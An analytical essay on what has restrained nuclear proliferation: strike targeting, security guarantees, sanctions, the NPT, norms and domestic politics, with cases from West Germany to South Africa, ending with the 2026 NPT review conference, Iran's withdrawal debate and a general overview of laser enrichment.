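A reactor suitable for making plutonium is one large building that takes years to construct and gives off a lot of heat when it runs, which makes it hard to hide or put underground. Iraq and Syria also depended on foreigners for their reactors, and France refused to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor. A centrifuge plant consists of many small machines, and a state that makes its own centrifuges can replace them a few at a time, in another building or inside a mountain.

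Timing also mattered. Israel hit both reactors before they had produced any plutonium, so neither Iraq nor Syria had any to save. Iran had been enriching uranium for most of two decades before the June 2025 strikes, and enriched uranium is easy to move. To strike a centrifuge programme equally early, an attacker would have to find the first small plant or workshop, which intelligence services have often failed to do.

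An attacker has a strong reason to bomb a reactor before it starts running, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over a wide area. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's unfinished reactor near Arak, which contained no nuclear fuel, but did not bomb the working power station at Bushehr. Uranium gas leaking from a bombed centrifuge plant is poisonous but much less radioactive than the material in a running reactor, and most of the danger stays near the plant. An attacker can therefore strike a centrifuge plant even after it starts running, but waiting gives the state more time to enrich uranium and move it elsewhere.

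## Did security guarantees and sanctions keep states from arming?

Many of the states best able to build nuclear weapons were allies of the United States, so it could hardly bomb them. Instead it promised to defend them and threatened to withdraw that protection if they built nuclear weapons. Together, the promise and the threat probably kept West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan from building a bomb. Sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but fear of them seems to have discouraged states that depended on the United States from starting one. Nobody has measured either effect well, because few states have tried to build nuclear weapons and the United States chose which states to protect.

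### What an ally's promise changes

A government under threat wants nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. If a nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend it, it already has much of that protection and doesn't have to pay for a weapons programme. Strong conventional forces can also reduce the need. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1974 that with enough conventional arms his country would not need a bomb. He may have been bargaining, since he had already started a weapons programme and wanted the United States to lift its arms embargo. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes him and a Brazilian navy minister who thought a Brazilian bomb would be stupid because Brazil faced no threats.

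A security guarantee keeps an ally from arming only if the ally believes it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and then built missiles that could reach American cities, defending Europe put those cities at risk. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. American troops on an ally's territory make the guarantee more believable, because an attack would probably kill some of them and draw the United States into the war.

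A threat to withdraw protection is most powerful while the bomb is still being built. If the protector discovers the programme and leaves, the weaker state has neither a guarantee nor a weapon, and its enemy has a reason to attack before the weapon is finished. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect a weak state with a powerful ally to get the bomb only when that ally can neither protect it reliably, which would remove its reason to want a bomb, nor make a serious threat to leave at once, which would stop it from building one.

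They base this on sixteen detailed histories of states that tried to arm. In an earlier article, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) had found that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm guarantee decide that the bomb is essential to their security. They published their rules for judging how much protection each state had, but it is hard to judge how reliable an ally looked to a government decades ago without being influenced by what that government later did.

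NATO membership did not stop France from testing a bomb in 1960. France also turned down an American offer to station nuclear weapons there. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, thinks French leaders wanted the bomb largely to remain a great power, since their programme began several years before Sputnik. If so, a better security guarantee would probably not have stopped them.

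### West Germany

West Germany bordered the Soviet bloc, had a strong industry and by 1960 ran one of the West's leading centrifuge programmes. In 1954, under the agreement that let it join NATO, it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere. Shortly after Sputnik, it began discussing joint production of nuclear weapons with France and Italy. The project collapsed under de Gaulle, but the West German government still did not rule out acquiring nuclear weapons.

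The United States both reassured West Germany and pressured it not to build nuclear weapons. It kept large forces there, and in 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where West German ministers could discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. American officials also made clear that West Germany could not keep the alliance if it built its own arsenal. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

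Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a security guarantee may not keep an ally from arming unless the guarantor also threatens to abandon it. West Germany was already in NATO when it considered a joint bomb, which supports his conclusion. But the American threat was not entirely believable, because the West Germans knew that leaving them undefended would badly weaken the American position in Europe.

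Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* compares West Germany with Japan and South Korea, and looks more briefly at five other countries. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable*, Lanoszka finds that American pressure mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence on the United States did more to stop a programme. He also considers American conventional forces in the region crucial for reassuring an ally. Lanoszka and Gerzhoy disagree about how much open threats added. A country that depends on American trade, reactors and troops may know what it could lose without being threatened.

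### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1969 President Nixon told America's Asian allies to do more for their own defence, and by 1971 he had withdrawn about 20,000 troops from South Korea, roughly a third of the American force there. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In June 1975, weeks after South Vietnam fell, Park told American journalists that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American protection.

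American officials threatened to hold up financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the whole relationship, including defence, was at risk. They also kept the remaining troops in place. South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. President Carter revived South Korea's doubts about American protection in 1977 by announcing that he would withdraw American ground troops, then suspended the plan in 1979.

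Bleek and Lorber (2013) conclude in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* that guarantees make states less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Their study includes South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. South Korea's programme did begin when the American commitment looked weak, but the United States offered reassurance and made threats at about the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

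Taiwan had even more reason to worry. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Taiwan began weapons research a few years later. It bought a research reactor from Canada and sped up its work as Nixon sought better relations with China. The United States had leverage because it supplied fuel for Taiwan's nuclear power stations. In 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised not to reprocess used fuel, and the following year the United States demanded that it end its remaining reprocessing work.

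The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980. It continued to sell Taiwan weapons but no longer had a formal duty to defend it. Taiwan secretly resumed some of its nuclear work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was already a US informer, fled to the United States. The Americans then made Taiwan close the research reactor. Taiwan's restraint after 1980 is better evidence that dependence on the United States deterred it from arming than that a security guarantee did. The United States also needed good intelligence to make its first success last.

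South Korea and Taiwan were both trying to make plutonium, which required large plants from foreign suppliers, so the United States had several years to notice and object. It might have less time with an ally that built a small centrifuge plant at home. These cases may therefore make coercion look more effective than it would be against a government that already has centrifuge engineers.

### Sanctions work best as a threat

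Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that the successes of sanctions are hard to see. For his book *Stopping the Bomb*, he counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a weapons programme that had already begun. They succeeded in three, or 14%. The failures included Pakistan and North Korea. With so few cases, reclassifying one would change the success rate by almost five percentage points.

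In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book, Matthew Fuhrmann explains why this rate is misleading. Counting fines does not show how well a speed limit works, because drivers who slow down to avoid a fine never get one. Similarly, a government that expects painful sanctions may never start a weapons programme. Those that start anyway are the most determined or the least exposed to sanctions, so sanctions usually fail against them.

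*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) tested whether the threat of sanctions kept states from seeking nuclear weapons, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000. Before the late 1970s, a state could not be sure that the United States would punish it for seeking a bomb. Congress then passed laws that made a penalty more likely. The 1976 Symington Amendment, for example, cut off American aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting full safeguards. After these changes, states that depended on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes, and only isolated governments still tried. Miller counts nearly a dozen states that began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple that have done so since.

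Miller's argument also explains why pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan. Both started their weapons programs before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect sanctions, and both had much to lose once the United States threatened them. Iran and Iraq depended far less on the United States. Fuhrmann notes that they still made concessions, though Iran's were temporary, when many countries imposed sanctions together and the sanctions did more harm than either had expected.

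The fall in new programmes after 1980 is harder to attribute to sanctions alone, because more states had joined the NPT and suppliers had tightened their rules. Miller accounted for each state's treaty membership and still found an effect from sanctions. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may also have changed what governments expected of one another, which membership data would not capture. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argues that Miller overlooks the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to restrain both countries' allies.

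Sanctions are also hard to separate from guarantees. Miller counts trade, aid and American troops as signs that a state depends on the United States. The troops make the guarantee more believable, but the United States can also threaten to withdraw them. A South Korean president who decided against a bomb in 1985 might have felt safe, feared losing American protection, or both.

The United States eased its sanctions on Pakistan when it had other priorities. In 1979 it cut off aid because of Pakistan's centrifuge programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Americans needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so they resumed large-scale aid while Pakistan continued to enrich uranium. Similarly, Coe points out that offers of aid failed because Pakistan expected to receive the aid whether or not it stopped enriching.

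A government also has to believe that sanctions will end if it complies. Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) that the United States has made this harder to believe. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that year, and NATO helped overthrow Qaddafi in 2011. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was still complying.

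A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, but both sides broke their promises. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. The United States then abandoned the agreement. When the two countries negotiated again during Trump's first term, North Korea seems to have feared ending up like Libya. Miller thinks such broken promises are more likely to prevent deals over existing nuclear programmes than to cause states to start new ones.

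### Why the statistics predict so little

Bleek and Lorber also compared many countries statistically, and found that security guarantees reduce a state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. The effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The result does not measure how many weapons programmes guarantees have prevented, and several features of the history make that number hard to estimate.

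Weapons programmes are very rare. A record of 150 countries over 50 years contains 7,500 yearly observations, but Hymans counts only 17 projects in which a government was clearly committed to a bomb. Predicting "no new programme" for every country in every year would be right more than 99% of the time without explaining why any programme began. Statistical findings about the causes therefore depend on a few cases, and changing the data for two or three of them can alter the results.

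Researchers also disagree about when those exceptions began. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) warn that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that few studies check whether other plausible dates would change their results. Brazil is an obvious example, since scholars still dispute its aims. Montgomery and Sagan add that the models leave out prestige and bureaucratic influence, which are hard to measure. Miller considers prestige the most important factor in France's case.

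Another difficulty is that the United States protects states that are already in danger. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries face a serious threat, that the United States gives 15 of them a security guarantee, and that a guarantee halves a country's risk of starting a weapons programme.

| Group | Countries | Risk of starting a programme | Programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened and protected | 15 | 20% | 3 |
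| Threatened and unprotected | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| Not threatened, unprotected | 80 | 5% | 4 |

In this invented example, 3 of the 15 protected countries (20%) start a weapons programme, compared with 6 of the 85 unprotected ones (7%). Guarantees appear to make a programme almost three times as likely, when they actually halve the risk. A researcher can correct the error by comparing only threatened countries, but the result then depends on the five that are unprotected.

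Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a weapons programme can also affect a security guarantee, because a protector may strengthen its commitment to persuade an ally to stop. If so, a government may start a programme partly to get a stronger guarantee. An analyst who looked only at the later years would see a strong guarantee and no bomb, but would miss the programme that had helped produce the guarantee.

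Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the explanations from earlier statistical studies. Most did not explain the past well, and even more failed to improve predictions. A model can fit the cases used to build it but fail on new ones, because it may reflect chance features of the original cases. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, a reply to Bell, agrees with his criticism but claims that most experts already knew how limited these studies were. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, tried to build a model for prediction and judged competing theories by how well they forecast cases not used to build it.

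Bell's results do not rule out that guarantees and sanctions can help keep states from arming. The histories of South Korea and Taiwan provide better evidence than the statistics, because they record what American officials demanded and what each government then gave up. But these two cases cannot show how often the same approach would work elsewhere, and the United States had unusually strong leverage over both governments.

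### What Ukraine gave up

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, nearly 2,000 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have found a way to use the weapons, but it would have had to maintain them without a complete weapons industry, and both Russia and the United States wanted them removed. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia, partly in exchange for reactor fuel that Russia made by diluting highly enriched uranium. The last warheads left in 1996.

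In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons but did not fight.

Many analysts concluded that other states would now want nuclear weapons. In a 2024 study, Miller accepts that the war strengthens the case for having them but doubts that many states will act on it. China did start its nuclear programme largely because it believed the United States had threatened it with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but the NPT did not exist then. A state that made the same choice today would face much stronger opposition.

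Russia's invasion of Ukraine also suggests that a real security guarantee has value. Ukraine was outside NATO, and Russia has not invaded the NATO members that border it and sent weapons to Ukraine. Finland and Sweden joined the alliance rather than build nuclear weapons, although Sweden had once developed centrifuges. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance such as NATO. He later said that Ukraine was not building nuclear weapons and had chosen NATO, but NATO has not admitted Ukraine.

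### Allies with new doubts

Miller wrote in 2024 that America had a good record of reassuring worried allies, but warned that this might not continue if Trump won a second term. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and several European governments soon began to discuss alternatives to American protection. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to become Germany's chancellor, proposed talks with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear protection. In March President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss whether France's arsenal could help defend its European allies.

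Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that month that Poland was talking seriously with France about the idea. He also said Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including some related to nuclear weapons. President Andrzej Duda preferred to have American nuclear weapons on Polish soil. Both men mainly wanted a stronger guarantee from an ally. Poland has no enrichment plant and would need many years to build an arsenal alone. A French guarantee would also raise de Gaulle's old question, in this case whether a French president would risk Paris to defend Warsaw.

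South Korea is better prepared to build a bomb. It has a large nuclear industry, and polls have consistently found public support for acquiring nuclear weapons. But respondents do not have to weigh losing reactor fuel, export markets or American troops, and the government elected in 2025 says it does not want a bomb. That November the United States agreed to support a process that could let South Korea enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for civilian use. This may help satisfy South Korea for now, but an enrichment plant would also shorten the time it needed to make weapons material if it lost confidence in the United States.

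Miller considers the danger greater in the Middle East, because the United States has less leverage over Iran than over its Asian allies. He also wrote that Iran had crossed many red lines without provoking an attack, but Iran was attacked in June 2025. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow quickly if Iran built a bomb. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan under which each treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. Their joint statement did not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has a nuclear guarantee or only a promise of conventional help.

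## Did the treaty, norms and domestic politics keep states from arming?

Sweden and Egypt both considered building nuclear weapons in the 1960s but built none, though neither had a defence treaty with the United States. American protection and pressure therefore can't explain every case of restraint. The NPT probably made weapons programmes rarer, but nobody can say by how much, because the states least interested in a bomb were the most likely to join. Scholars have also pointed to a norm against nuclear weapons, governments' dependence on foreign trade, and how leaders see their own nation. Each of these factors explains restraint well in some countries and poorly in others.

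### What members promise

The NPT opened for signature in 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the category to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

| Article | Who it binds | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Do not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states make them |
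| II | All other members | Do not acquire or make nuclear weapons |
| III | Mainly the other members | Accept IAEA safeguards |
| IV | All members | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and cooperate on it |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | May leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests |

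Many governments disliked the treaty's two classes of membership. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

The NPT does little to prevent nuclear latency. It does not mention enrichment, and most members take Article IV to allow it under inspection, so a state can own a plant large enough to supply a weapons programme without breaking the treaty.

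In return for giving up nuclear weapons, a member of the NPT gets access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states will negotiate disarmament, and the same pledge to give up weapons from its neighbours. The neighbours' pledge may matter more to it than the other two benefits. Scheinman (2021) describes a long dispute among members over whether disarmament treaties influence other states' decisions about the bomb. States kept joining the NPT while the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew until the mid-1980s. That suggests disarmament was not the main reason most of them joined, though it may matter more to whether they accept stricter rules.

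### Did joining make a difference?

A country that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by joining the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how this makes it hard to tell whether the treaty itself restrains its members. One government joins because it never wanted a bomb. Another wants one but joins under pressure, and then finds a secret programme too risky. In a third country, a new leader inherits a treaty he would never have signed and is afraid to leave it. All three countries look the same in the data, and any that wanted a bomb has no reason to admit it.

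Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that looked about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

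If the matching worked, membership cut the risk by more than four-fifths. But matching can only use what researchers can observe, and governments hide a private wish for a bomb. CSIS notes that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse the result. A smaller one could still account for part of the gap. The comparison also becomes harder over time, because by the end of 1998 only India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba remained outside the treaty, and the first three had nuclear weapons.

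Jeffrey Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) also accounts for the fact that states choose whether to join, and concludes that the treaty has restrained its members. Kaplow links compliance to confidence in the treaty's record. A government that sees others cheat has less reason to believe that they will match its own restraint. If he is right, one country's violation can make other members less likely to comply.

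Hymans gives the NPT less credit, noting that weapons projects were already running late in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections were still weak. But he explains why projects failed after they began, while Fuhrmann and Lupu ask how often governments pursued weapons at all. The treaty could have discouraged many governments from starting, even if it did little to hinder those that started anyway.

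No country has built nuclear weapons while in the NPT and under its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. That success is limited, because North Korea was still a member when it ran the reactor that produced the material for its first bomb.

### Sweden, Egypt and the norm against the bomb

A norm is a shared expectation about how a state ought to behave. Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) describes three ways norms can affect a government. Leaders may come to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless. They may still want the weapons but give them up to avoid disapproval. Or they may follow the example of countries they admire.

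Sweden supports her case. In the 1950s its military commanders wanted nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, and government scientists worked on a design. Swedes debated the question openly, as they might have debated a new fighter aircraft, and in a 1957 poll more favoured a Swedish bomb than opposed it. The women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats campaigned against it, the cabinet postponed a decision, and by the late 1960s most Swedes opposed a bomb. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and became one of the most active governments in disarmament talks.

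Swedish leaders also had practical reasons not to build a bomb. It would have taken money from conventional forces, and many officers privately expected American help in a war. Montgomery includes Sweden among the countries that explored nuclear weapons but lacked a clear reason to continue. Still, public opinion did change, and an elected government would have found a weapons programme much harder to defend in 1968 than in 1957.

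Egypt is a harder case for Rublee's argument. It fought four wars with Israel between 1948 and 1973 and knew that Israel probably had nuclear weapons by the last of them. It signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, under President Anwar Sadat, because it hoped that Israel would join too. Rublee emphasises Egypt's wish for good standing in a treaty that most of the world had accepted. But by then Sadat had made peace with Israel, was receiving large amounts of American aid and wanted to buy Western power reactors, which practically required ratification. Egypt also had little nuclear industry to give up. A norm may have made ratification easier, but Egypt would probably have acted much the same without one.

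### Governments that live by trade

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen ties a government's nuclear choices to how it stays in power. She argues that leaders who promise growth through exports and foreign investment have to reassure trading partners, lenders and their own business supporters, all of whom a weapons programme would alarm. Leaders who rely on state industries, protected markets and the army lose less from isolation, and may gain from a foreign threat that unites the country behind them.

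This fits much of the contrast between East Asia and the Middle East. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by exporting and have no nuclear weapons. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Qaddafi relied on state oil sales, restricted most foreign business and sought nuclear weapons. North Korea has the most closed economy in East Asia and is the only one of the region's smaller states with nuclear weapons. Egypt also fits, since Sadat began opening its economy in the 1970s, several years before he ratified the treaty.

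Solingen's argument does not fully explain South Korea or India. Park Chung-hee built South Korea's export economy, but he also began its secret nuclear weapons programme. The argument explains why he had so much to lose when the United States objected, but not why he started the programme. India opened its economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons seven years later. The sanctions that followed turned out to be mild and brief.

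Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for their defence, so Solingen's evidence is hard to separate from the evidence for alliances and sanctions.

### Pride, fear and national identity

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans asks why so few leaders want the bomb. He sorts leaders by whether they see their country's main rival as wholly alien or as part of a wider community that includes both countries, and by whether they believe their own nation can match or surpass that rival. Leaders who see the rival as alien feel fear, and those who think highly of their nation feel pride. Hymans calls leaders with both beliefs *oppositional nationalists* and argues that only they are likely to decide to seek nuclear weapons. Fear makes the bomb seem urgent, and pride makes them sure they can build and control it.

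Hymans measured these beliefs by counting leaders' references to their own country and others in major speeches, rather than inferring them from what the leaders later did. Few leaders qualified as oppositional nationalists, which would explain why few states have sought nuclear weapons, even among those able to build them.

Argentina is Hymans's best case. Its leaders enriched uranium, were intensely proud of their nuclear industry, and refused for decades to join the NPT. But they generally saw Brazil as a competitor rather than a mortal enemy, and Hymans finds no decision to build a weapon, though an outsider judging by the country's plants and its hostility to the treaty would have expected one.

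India fits Hymans's argument less well. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whom Hymans classes as an oppositional nationalist, became prime minister in March 1998, and India tested nuclear weapons that May. But India had exploded its first device in 1974 under Indira Gandhi. Rajiv Gandhi proposed worldwide disarmament at the United Nations in 1988 and is thought to have approved work on usable weapons soon afterwards. Another prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, prepared a test in 1995 and called it off after American satellites detected the preparations. Vajpayee's beliefs may explain why India tested in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power, but they can't explain why he had weapons ready to test.

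### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987. Both were outside the NPT, and each faced the possibility that the other was preparing a bomb. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

Argentina and Brazil had begun to repair relations while both were military dictatorships. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After civilians took power, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, the presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. Brazil told Argentina about its success in enriching uranium before announcing it publicly. In 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil symbolically closed a deep shaft that the military had dug, apparently for a nuclear test.

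The 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. These inspectors know the technology and have a national interest in finding anything wrong. The IAEA also inspects the plants, which guards against the two countries being lenient with each other. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Brazil did not have to give up its centrifuges. It now enriches uranium for its power reactors, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA argued over how much of the centrifuges inspectors could see. They agreed on arrangements that let the agency check the uranium while Brazil kept its design private. Argentine inspectors also visit the Brazilian plant, which makes it much less alarming to Argentina than a secret plant would be.

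Collor and Argentina's Carlos Menem were both opening their economies when they completed the deal, which fits Solingen's explanation. The absence of real enmity fits Hymans's. Neither explanation works as well for the first steps, which generals took while running protected economies. The rivalry had been mild for longer than any of the governments had lasted, so its mildness probably mattered most. It is also the condition that hostile neighbours would find hardest to copy.

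### Why South Africa destroyed its weapons

South Africa had six nuclear weapons when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, and was working on a seventh. Within months he decided to dismantle them. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the former arsenal to parliament in March 1993. Montgomery regards South Africa as the only state that truly possessed nuclear weapons and gave them up.

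South Africa's white government had built its nuclear weapons when it feared Soviet influence in southern Africa and had no allies it could count on. By the end of 1988, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and South Africa had accepted independence for neighbouring Namibia. The Cold War was also ending, so the weapons had lost most of their purpose.

De Klerk stressed the change in the military threat, which explains why South Africa no longer needed the bombs, but the country could have kept them in storage. He also wanted to end its isolation, and a secret arsenal would have got in the way. Many observers suspect he also wanted to keep the weapons from a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC). The timing fits all of these reasons, since he was planning to negotiate with the ANC and seek an end to sanctions in the same months.

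South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium it removed from its weapons, put it under IAEA inspection, and later used some of it to make medical isotopes. It therefore remained much closer to having a weapon than a state starting from nothing would be.

### Do norms only follow interests?

Sceptics can explain all these cases without appealing to a norm. Sweden saved money, Egypt received aid, South Africa escaped isolation, and the strongest states wrote the rules to suit themselves. The NPT was due to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the extension to American power. It argues that after the Soviet Union collapsed, states outside the treaty could no longer play one superpower against the other, and the United States could entrench a system that many considered unjust.

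Hymans also doubts that states sacrifice anything by forgoing nuclear weapons. He argues that the weapons are useless for almost all military purposes because their effects are so large and indiscriminate, and that governments seeking new arsenals have come to look paranoid and power-mad. He says the norm has survived the exposure of Israel's arsenal and the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests because following it suits most states anyway.

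But a norm can also change what is in a state's interest. South Africa gained from joining the NPT because other governments cared whether it had nuclear weapons. Power also can't fully explain the change in how governments talk about these weapons. In the 1950s, Swedish commanders publicly asked for the bomb. Iran's government has enriched uranium to 60% and defied the United States for decades, yet it still says it doesn't want nuclear weapons. Denials are easy to make, but a government that has to deny a programme must also hide it from trading partners and many of its own officials, which makes the work slower and riskier.

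A clear test of the norm against nuclear weapons would need a state that wanted a bomb, could build one, expected no serious penalty and still held back because it thought the bomb was wrong. Sweden comes closest, but it also had other reasons for holding back. There is reasonable evidence that the norm makes restraint easier and more durable, but hardly any that the norm alone can restrain a frightened government.

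### The treaty under strain

North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration. It suspended the withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea until 2006.

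Wan points out in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) that no other state has withdrawn, but members increasingly fail to agree on anything else. They meet about every five years to review the treaty, and any final document needs unanimous approval. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

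The 2026 conference failed on 22 May, after four weeks of talks in New York. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to submit the eight-page draft for adoption. He told reporters that an important reason was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

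Negotiators had already removed much of the draft's substance. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists several of the cuts, including concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which limited their arsenals until it expired in February. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep the demand that North Korea disarm, but Russia objected, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states also forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament talks, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

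Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. That might make agreement easier, but the cuts suggest that even without the Iran paragraph, the conference would have agreed on very little.

A failed conference leaves every member's obligations in place. Earlier conferences ended without agreement in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and no member left as a result. The only withdrawal came less than three years after the 2000 conference, which agreed on an ambitious disarmament plan. The conferences are therefore a poor guide to whether states will seek weapons, but better evidence of how hard it would be to strengthen the treaty. The next conference is not until 2031.

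Iran is a more immediate danger to the NPT. In September 2026, 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal under Article X, arguing that inspections had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies choose targets, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. Members were still debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). Later that month Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said bills were ready and parliament could pass one quickly if Iran's leaders decided to leave. The leaders had not decided to leave by the start of December. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership, so withdrawal would also end its legal duty to account for the missing uranium.

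## Would laser enrichment change the picture?

Laser enrichment might one day let a state make weapons-grade uranium in a smaller building than centrifuges need. But nobody has run a commercial laser plant, and no state is known to have used lasers to make enough material for a weapon. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a laser plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which could start production by 2030. Critics fear that success there would spread the technology. A small centrifuge plant is already cheap and hard to detect, so lasers would make much difference only if they were easier to build than centrifuges, and so far they have been much harder.

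### How a laser tells two isotopes apart

Atoms and molecules absorb light only at certain frequencies, which differ very slightly between uranium-235 and uranium-238. A laser emits light at nearly a single frequency, so engineers can tune it to one that uranium-235 absorbs more strongly than uranium-238 does. The absorbed energy changes how the uranium-235 behaves, and a second step uses that change to separate the isotopes.

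The main American programme, which ended in 1999, shone lasers through vaporised uranium metal. The light gave the uranium-235 atoms an electric charge, and an electric field drew them out. In the 1990s, the Australian company Silex Systems invented a different process, SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), which uses uranium hexafluoride, the same gas used in centrifuge plants. The details are secret, but according to CSIS's *SILEX*, an infrared laser alters how the molecules containing uranium-235 behave in a fast stream of gas, and equipment further along collects gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235.

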